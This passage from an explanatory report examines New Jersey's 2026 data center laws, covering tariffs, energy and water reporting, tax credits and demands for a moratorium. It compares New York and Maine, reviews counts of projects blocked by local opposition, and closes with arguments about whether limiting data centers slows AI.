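
### A separate electricity rate

The law that Sherrill signed on 7 July gives the state regulator, the NJBPU, a year to write standards for serving large data centers. Utilities then have 180 days to propose tariffs (the prices and conditions for a class of customers) that follow those standards, so the new rates may not apply until 2028.

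Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), a large data center must pay for the lines, substations and other equipment that a utility builds solely or mainly to serve it. A new one must also guarantee payment for at least 85 percent of the electricity supply it requests, normally for ten years. An owner who asked for 100 megawatts and used only 40 would still pay for 85. Without such a guarantee, households could have to pay for equipment that a data center doesn't fully use.

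Developers sometimes approach several utilities about the same project, which makes future demand look larger than it will be. The law requires them to disclose similar requests elsewhere. The disclosures could affect electricity bills, because most of the capacity cost attributed to data centers in one recent PJM auction was for ones that had not been built.

In a grid emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers, except for critical equipment, before they cut power to homes. Data center owners can pay other customers to use less electricity at peak times, for instance by installing batteries, and count the reduction toward their own capacity needs. The State of New Jersey called this arrangement the first of its kind.

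The law does more to address the cost of power lines than the price of electricity. It does not change federal regulators' authority over the wholesale market. New Jersey can charge its large data centers for a share of the extra capacity that PJM plans to buy outside its main auction, but it cannot stop new demand in Ohio or Virginia from raising the price that a New Brunswick household pays.

The July law directs the regulator to "incentivize" clean generation and storage. The State of New Jersey overstated this in August when it said the law "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy".

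The law makes 50 megawatts the highest size threshold the regulator may choose for the tariff. Reports of this threshold were also slightly inaccurate. *New Jersey Lawmakers Approve Bill Creating Large Load Data Center Tariff* (Oladimeji, 2026) described a tariff for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The Jersey Vindicator noted that regulators could apply the rules to smaller buildings, but they would have to set the threshold at about a sixth of the maximum to cover an 8-megawatt building.

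The law also requires the regulator to count data centers together if they have the same owner, stand on adjoining sites or share major equipment. Read literally, this would put seven 8-megawatt buildings with one owner over the 50-megawatt line, even in seven different towns. That partly answers the residents' argument that small data centers add up, although it would miss the same buildings if each had a different owner. Whether the New Brunswick data center would have been counted with others would have depended on its operator, which nobody ever named.

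### Reports on energy and water

The reporting law has no minimum size, so it would have covered the New Brunswick data center. McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, explain that owners must report to the NJBPU every six months. The reports cover total electricity use, the amounts used for cooling and for computers, backup power, water sources, and total and peak daily water use. The law exempts computing facilities that hospitals and other health care providers run mainly for themselves, but it would not exempt a commercial data center that rented space to New Brunswick's hospitals.

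Data centers that had operated for at least a year had to file their first reports by 27 November. The regulator has 30 days to publish each one, so the public should see them by the end of December. The requirement lasts three years for each facility unless the regulator makes it permanent.

Accounts differ on how much the public will learn. The news site New Jersey Monitor reported, in an article reposted by Good Good Good, that the state would release summaries and that the law limits access under the open records act. McKillop and McGowan write that the regulator must publish the reports, and that only the additional efficiency figures from data centers that receive state incentives are confidential. The lawyers' account is more specific and probably right.

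Ben Dziobek complained, correctly, that the law neither caps what data centers can use nor requires anyone to audit their reports. The lack of an audit requirement may matter less for electricity, since the regulator also oversees the utilities that bill the data centers. Water use would be harder to check where a data center has its own wells.

The report would have come much too late for the residents of New Brunswick. They needed an estimate of the building's demand in February 2026, before the council voted, and a data center doesn't file a report until it opens. But reports from other small data centers in the state could help residents of another town that faces a proposal. They could divide an existing building's electricity use by its floor area and apply the result to the proposed one, instead of relying on ratios that range from 50 to 300 watts per square foot.

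### Tax credits, wages and community benefits

In 2024, two years before Sherrill's plan, New Jersey enacted a law offering AI companies and large AI data centers up to $500 million in tax credits, according to *New Jersey gave data centers $500 million, then pretended to protect residents* (Devine, 2026). It passed the state Senate 40–0. To qualify, a project generally had to invest at least $100 million and create at least 100 new full-time jobs.

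CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, won $250 million of the credits for a data center in Kenilworth, in northern New Jersey. It promised 143 jobs there, according to sjclimate.news, or about $1.7 million in credits per job. Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break* reported that the site could eventually need up to 250 megawatts.

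In the summer of 2026 the legislature withdrew the other $250 million in tax credits, which no company had claimed. The Assembly voted 74–4 for the withdrawal (Seewald, 2026, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*). CoreWeave keeps its award as long as it meets the conditions. The withdrawn credits went back to two general business programs, so the state did not save $250 million in cash. The New Brunswick data center could not have qualified for the credits, since it would probably have employed fewer than ten people.

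The labor part of the plan is guidance on when developers must pay the prevailing wage, a rate the state sets for each construction trade, and when they can sign a project labor agreement, which fixes pay and conditions with unions before work begins. These standards could have applied on Jersey Avenue if the project had received the right kind of public money, but they would have affected only the workers building the data center, not its neighbors.

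A community benefit agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises a town or local groups something in return for hosting a project. NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* offers towns advice, a template and examples for these agreements. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Google pays about $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building into a community fund, and the city exempts the project from about 70 percent of its property tax for 20 years. El Paso, Texas, gave Meta an 80 percent tax reduction for 35 years. In 2026 opponents tried and failed to persuade the city council to end that agreement.

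These examples suggest that a town should compare the payments with the taxes it gives up before calling the difference a benefit. Towns also have few good agreements to use as models. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, could find only eight signed agreements with data centers nationwide and needed public records requests to get several of them.

New Brunswick could have sought terms of this kind in its contract with the redeveloper, without help from the state. The city would have had the most leverage before it adopted the plan, because a New Jersey planning board cannot later demand an unrelated payment for approving a permitted building. The council did get a four-acre park, without a data center to pay for it, by writing the park into the plan.

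### The demand for a moratorium

In May, 60 environmental, labor and grassroots groups urged Sherrill to use her emergency powers to ban new data centers until the state had new regulations. A separate petition, the Pinelands Preservation Alliance's *Petition to the Governor of New Jersey*, asks for a three-year halt. It had 9,847 signatures, less than double the number collected by the campaign against one small data center in East Greenwich.

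The petition's best argument is that municipal officials approve data centers whose effects on the power grid and groundwater reach far beyond the town, often without the expertise to assess them. It cites Vineland, where construction began before anyone had done an environmental assessment. A pause would give the state time to study the data centers' combined demand and write standards for siting and noise, neither of which the 2026 laws provide.

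Sherrill's spokesman, Darwin Pham, replied that she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study on the issue", Hayes reported. Pham added that the Sierra Club and New Jersey Citizen Action supported her approach. But environmentalists are divided. Jeff Tittel, who used to run the Sierra Club's New Jersey chapter, argued in the title of a commentary that the bills "aren't guardrails. They're green lights" (Tittel, 2026). He complains that reporting requirements do little to slow construction, which is true, but they were not meant to slow it.

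The governor told Politico in an interview that each town should decide for itself whether to allow data centers, because some towns are probably unsuitable for them and others probably make sense (Kahn, 2026, *Sherrill*). She thought a town could bargain for a community center or money for its schools.

Not all local officials who had passed bans wanted the state to do the same. Chris Pollak, the Republican who introduced Jackson's ban, told Hayes that a statewide moratorium "might be aggressive off the start" and that a data center could suit some communities. Daniel Croson, a Republican on the township committee in Warren, in Somerset County, wanted a full moratorium until the state had studied the issue.

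Abe Silverman, the Johns Hopkins energy researcher, doubts that a pause in New Jersey would do much for electricity prices. He told Hayes that most of the effect on the state's prices comes from other PJM states, whereas a statewide moratorium "really makes a difference" in New York, which has its own grid operator.

Vineland and Kenilworth, two of the largest projects in the state, would together draw up to 550 megawatts, less than 3 percent of the data center demand that PJM forecasts for 2028/29. A moratorium on new projects would not stop either one.

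But his argument concerns only prices. The petition is mainly about effects such as noise, exhaust and water use, which a pause would prevent in New Jersey whatever Virginia did.

None of the proposals seems aimed at a building like New Brunswick's. The petition asks for a halt to "large-scale" data centers without defining them. ANJEC, which supports it, defines a "hyperscale" data center as one that needs at least 100 megawatts or provides 5 megawatts per 10,000 square feet. A 27,000-square-foot building would meet the second test only at 13.5 megawatts or more. A state bill introduced in September would impose a six-month moratorium on data centers over 10 megawatts. The New Brunswick building would have exceeded that limit only if its owner had filled it with dense AI equipment.

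### New York and Maine

New York was the first state to pause large data centers. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a separate one-year moratorium by executive order, which is quicker than a statute but can be revoked by the governor at any time.

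Hochul also ordered the state's development agency to write a framework for what data centers should offer their host communities. The government watchdog group Reinvent Albany warned in its submission, *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), that many such deals are "pay-offs to buy the political acquiescence of local power brokers". It wanted the money to go toward reducing the harm a project does. The same warning applies to New Jersey's benefit agreements, which a town's leaders may negotiate with little public involvement.

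By December, legislators in New York were calling the state's moratorium too weak. On December 2, they rallied for a stricter bill that was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Maine's legislature acted before New York's, passing a bill to pause data centers of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Mills said she would have accepted a pause that exempted a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, where many people wanted the investment. She then set up an advisory council by executive order to study large data centers, and it was still meeting in August (Maine Data Center Advisory Council, 2026).

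Jay and New Brunswick both had a derelict industrial site, but Jay had lost its main employer and had few other investors to choose from, while New Brunswick had a developer who could build 660 apartments with or without the data center. A statewide rule treats two such towns alike, which is a decent argument for Sherrill's position.

### Federal efforts to limit state and local rules

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states and local governments from enforcing most rules on AI models and systems for ten years. The Senate removed the provision.

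NJTODAY.NEWS's *Kean voted four times to stop New Jersey from regulating AI* (2026) argues that the provision could have blocked New Jersey's protections against higher electricity costs. This seems doubtful, because the provision concerned rules on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, while the tariff law applies to any large data center, whatever software it runs. Zoning bans would probably have been safe for the same reason, although a developer could have argued otherwise in court.

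President Donald Trump has encouraged data center construction and ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for projects over 100 megawatts. But in his December 2025 order seeking a national AI law, he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The federal government can avoid local zoning on its own land, and it has offered several Energy Department sites to developers. No known federal law stops a town like New Brunswick from removing data centers from a redevelopment plan.

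Trump has relied on persuasion, saying that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. This does not seem to have worked. Agence France-Presse's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reported that voters in dozens of cities approved limits or bans in the November midterm elections. Later that month, some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, called for a national moratorium.

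### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a company that sells intelligence about AI, publishes the best-known national figures. Its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That roughly matched its total for all of 2025.

The number fell in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A separate count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, covers only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's third-quarter results.

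| Period in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Projects | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| July–September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | $4 billion |

These figures should not be added together because they may overlap. A project that was delayed in both winter and spring could appear in the first two rows, and also in the third if its developer abandoned it in August.

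Data Center Watch's total also combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and the free summary does not separate the two. A developer loses far less by waiting three months for a hearing than by abandoning a site. The group's first report, which covered 2023 to early 2025, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, blocked projects made up about $37 billion of the $130 billion total. This is only a rough estimate, because opponents had become much better organized by then.

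Relae's figures are better evidence of what opponents have stopped. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. The total of 16 was more than double the seven recorded a year earlier. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, puts the value of all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, but that is impossible if one quarter accounted for $64 billion, so the figure should presumably be $271 billion.

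Deciding why a project failed takes some judgment. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, whose developer withdrew after protests and petitions but blamed delays from changes to the zoning ordinance. Data Center Watch acknowledges that regulation, utility capacity and an aging grid also hold projects back. The group has some commercial interest in finding a lot of political risk, because its customers want to know about it. Activists, who have the opposite aim, also benefit from the same large number.

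It is unclear whether the 75 projects include the one in New Brunswick. According to the report, in some places "the mere rumor of a data center was enough to trigger organized resistance", which fits the city well. At $10 million to $60 million per megawatt (the higher figure includes AI servers), a 6.4-megawatt building would have been worth $64 million to about $380 million, far less than the $1 billion in some headlines.

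The biggest gap in the figures is the lack of data on projects that moved. If a company loses a site in one county and builds the same data center in the next, the first county has a cancellation, but the industry has lost only time and some money. No published count of such moves has been found. The $64 billion is therefore an upper limit on the AI construction lost to the 16 cancellations, and the real loss could be much smaller.

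### Whether refusals slow AI

The cancellations are noticeable but not crippling compared with the amount of construction under way. In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $500 billion that year, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. Relae's $64 billion in one quarter would come to $256 billion over a year, about half of what the three companies planned to spend. That comparison overstates the effect, because companies spend the money for a large campus over many years, and some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or financing.

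The comparison in megawatts is less certain. The $64 billion represents a little over 1,000 megawatts if it includes AI servers, but could represent more than 6,000 if it covers only the buildings and their electrical equipment. According to the real estate company CBRE (Vincent, 2026), capacity in the main American markets had reached 10,900 megawatts by the middle of the year. One quarter's cancellations were therefore equal to between roughly a tenth and more than half of that capacity.

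Construction still reached a record in the first half of 2026. Only 1.4 percent of the space in those markets was vacant, so customers were taking almost everything that opened. That leaves companies little spare capacity when a project fails.

How much a refusal slows AI depends on what is in shortest supply. If it is chips or gas turbines, a company that loses a site can send them to another one, and total computing power hardly changes. A refusal matters more if the shortage is of land with a grid connection and a permit, because such sites are hard to replace. Vincent's article lists local approvals alongside power and fiber as a constraint on where companies can build, which suggests that permits have started to matter. But *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late, and local protests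 are probably not the main reason for delays on that scale, since grid connections and equipment backlogs affect far more projects.

TechSpot reported that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large ones that Data Center Watch had begun tracking in that period. The share of all projects that were blocked or delayed is probably lower, because the group exists to track opposition and is more likely to notice a project that people are fighting.

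So far, local opposition has probably made AI infrastructure somewhat slower and more expensive to build in the United States, and changed where companies build it. New Brunswick's contribution was negligible, because its data center would have added only 6.4 megawatts to a market of 10,900, or about 0.06 percent, and nobody had shown that it would run AI.

### The arguments over local refusal

People who defend a town's right to refuse a data center usually argue that its residents have to live with the building. Charlie Kratovil told Devine that data centers were coming for "our energy, land, and water with little or no regard for communities". Sherrill accepts a town's right to refuse but wants data centers to remain possible elsewhere. Local consent is a good rule for noise, exhaust and land use, but it works less well for electricity prices. A town cannot control those prices by refusing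 a building, and people elsewhere have to pay them if it approves one.

Business groups see Sherrill's rules as a reason to build. Michele Siekerka, who leads the New Jersey Business & Industry Association, called the May plan "a signal that this growing and critical industry is welcome", The Jersey Vindicator reported. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion data center in Utah, has claimed that Chinese organizations fund national groups that oppose such projects. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence for this.

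Construction unions want the work, as the electricians' representative Jason Cary told the crowd in East Vincent Township. But labor groups also signed the May letter calling for a moratorium. A union whose members wire buildings gains far more from a data center than one whose members are affected only through their electricity bills.

A town that refuses a data center may push it onto a community less able to object. Asbury Park's mayor, Tom Moor, thought places with plenty of land might be able to take them, but Vineland had plenty of land and its residents have been living with a data center's hum. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that developers were already moving beyond their usual markets into rural communities with little experience of large projects. Sherrill has complained of the same problem on a regional scale, telling Politico that Virginia's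 data centers were "sucking all the power out of PJM". If projects refused by New Jersey's towns go to other PJM states, the towns avoid the noise but still pay the higher capacity price.

The protesters in New Brunswick hardly mentioned the dangers of AI itself. Devine writes in an aside in his commentary that industry representatives admit that data centers "carry the risk of causing human extinction". The leaders of several AI companies signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But they meant what future AI systems might do, and a building full of ordinary web servers poses no such risk.

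Other people do want to limit data centers because of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for governments to shut down all large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. He said these limits had to apply worldwide, because otherwise training would move to countries without them.

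There are also safety arguments against such limits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that developing AI sooner could make progress more gradual, because there would be less unused computing power for a new method to exploit all at once. On this view, a pause that stopped data centers but not research might end with a sudden jump in what AI could do. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, so Altman had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2024 that democracies should scale up AI quickly to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. A halt in the United States alone would make that harder.

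Municipal bans are a poor way to pursue Sanders's and Yudkowsky's goals. Most treat a small server hall for hospital records the same as a campus that trains the most powerful models, and none applies beyond the town line. They could still help indirectly by showing Congress that voters will support limits on AI construction. Vila thinks opposition has already become part of the national argument, with critics of AI on both the right and the left. But a federal law to slow dangerous AI would presumably apply only to the largest training sites, so a 6-megawatt building on Jersey Avenue could still open.
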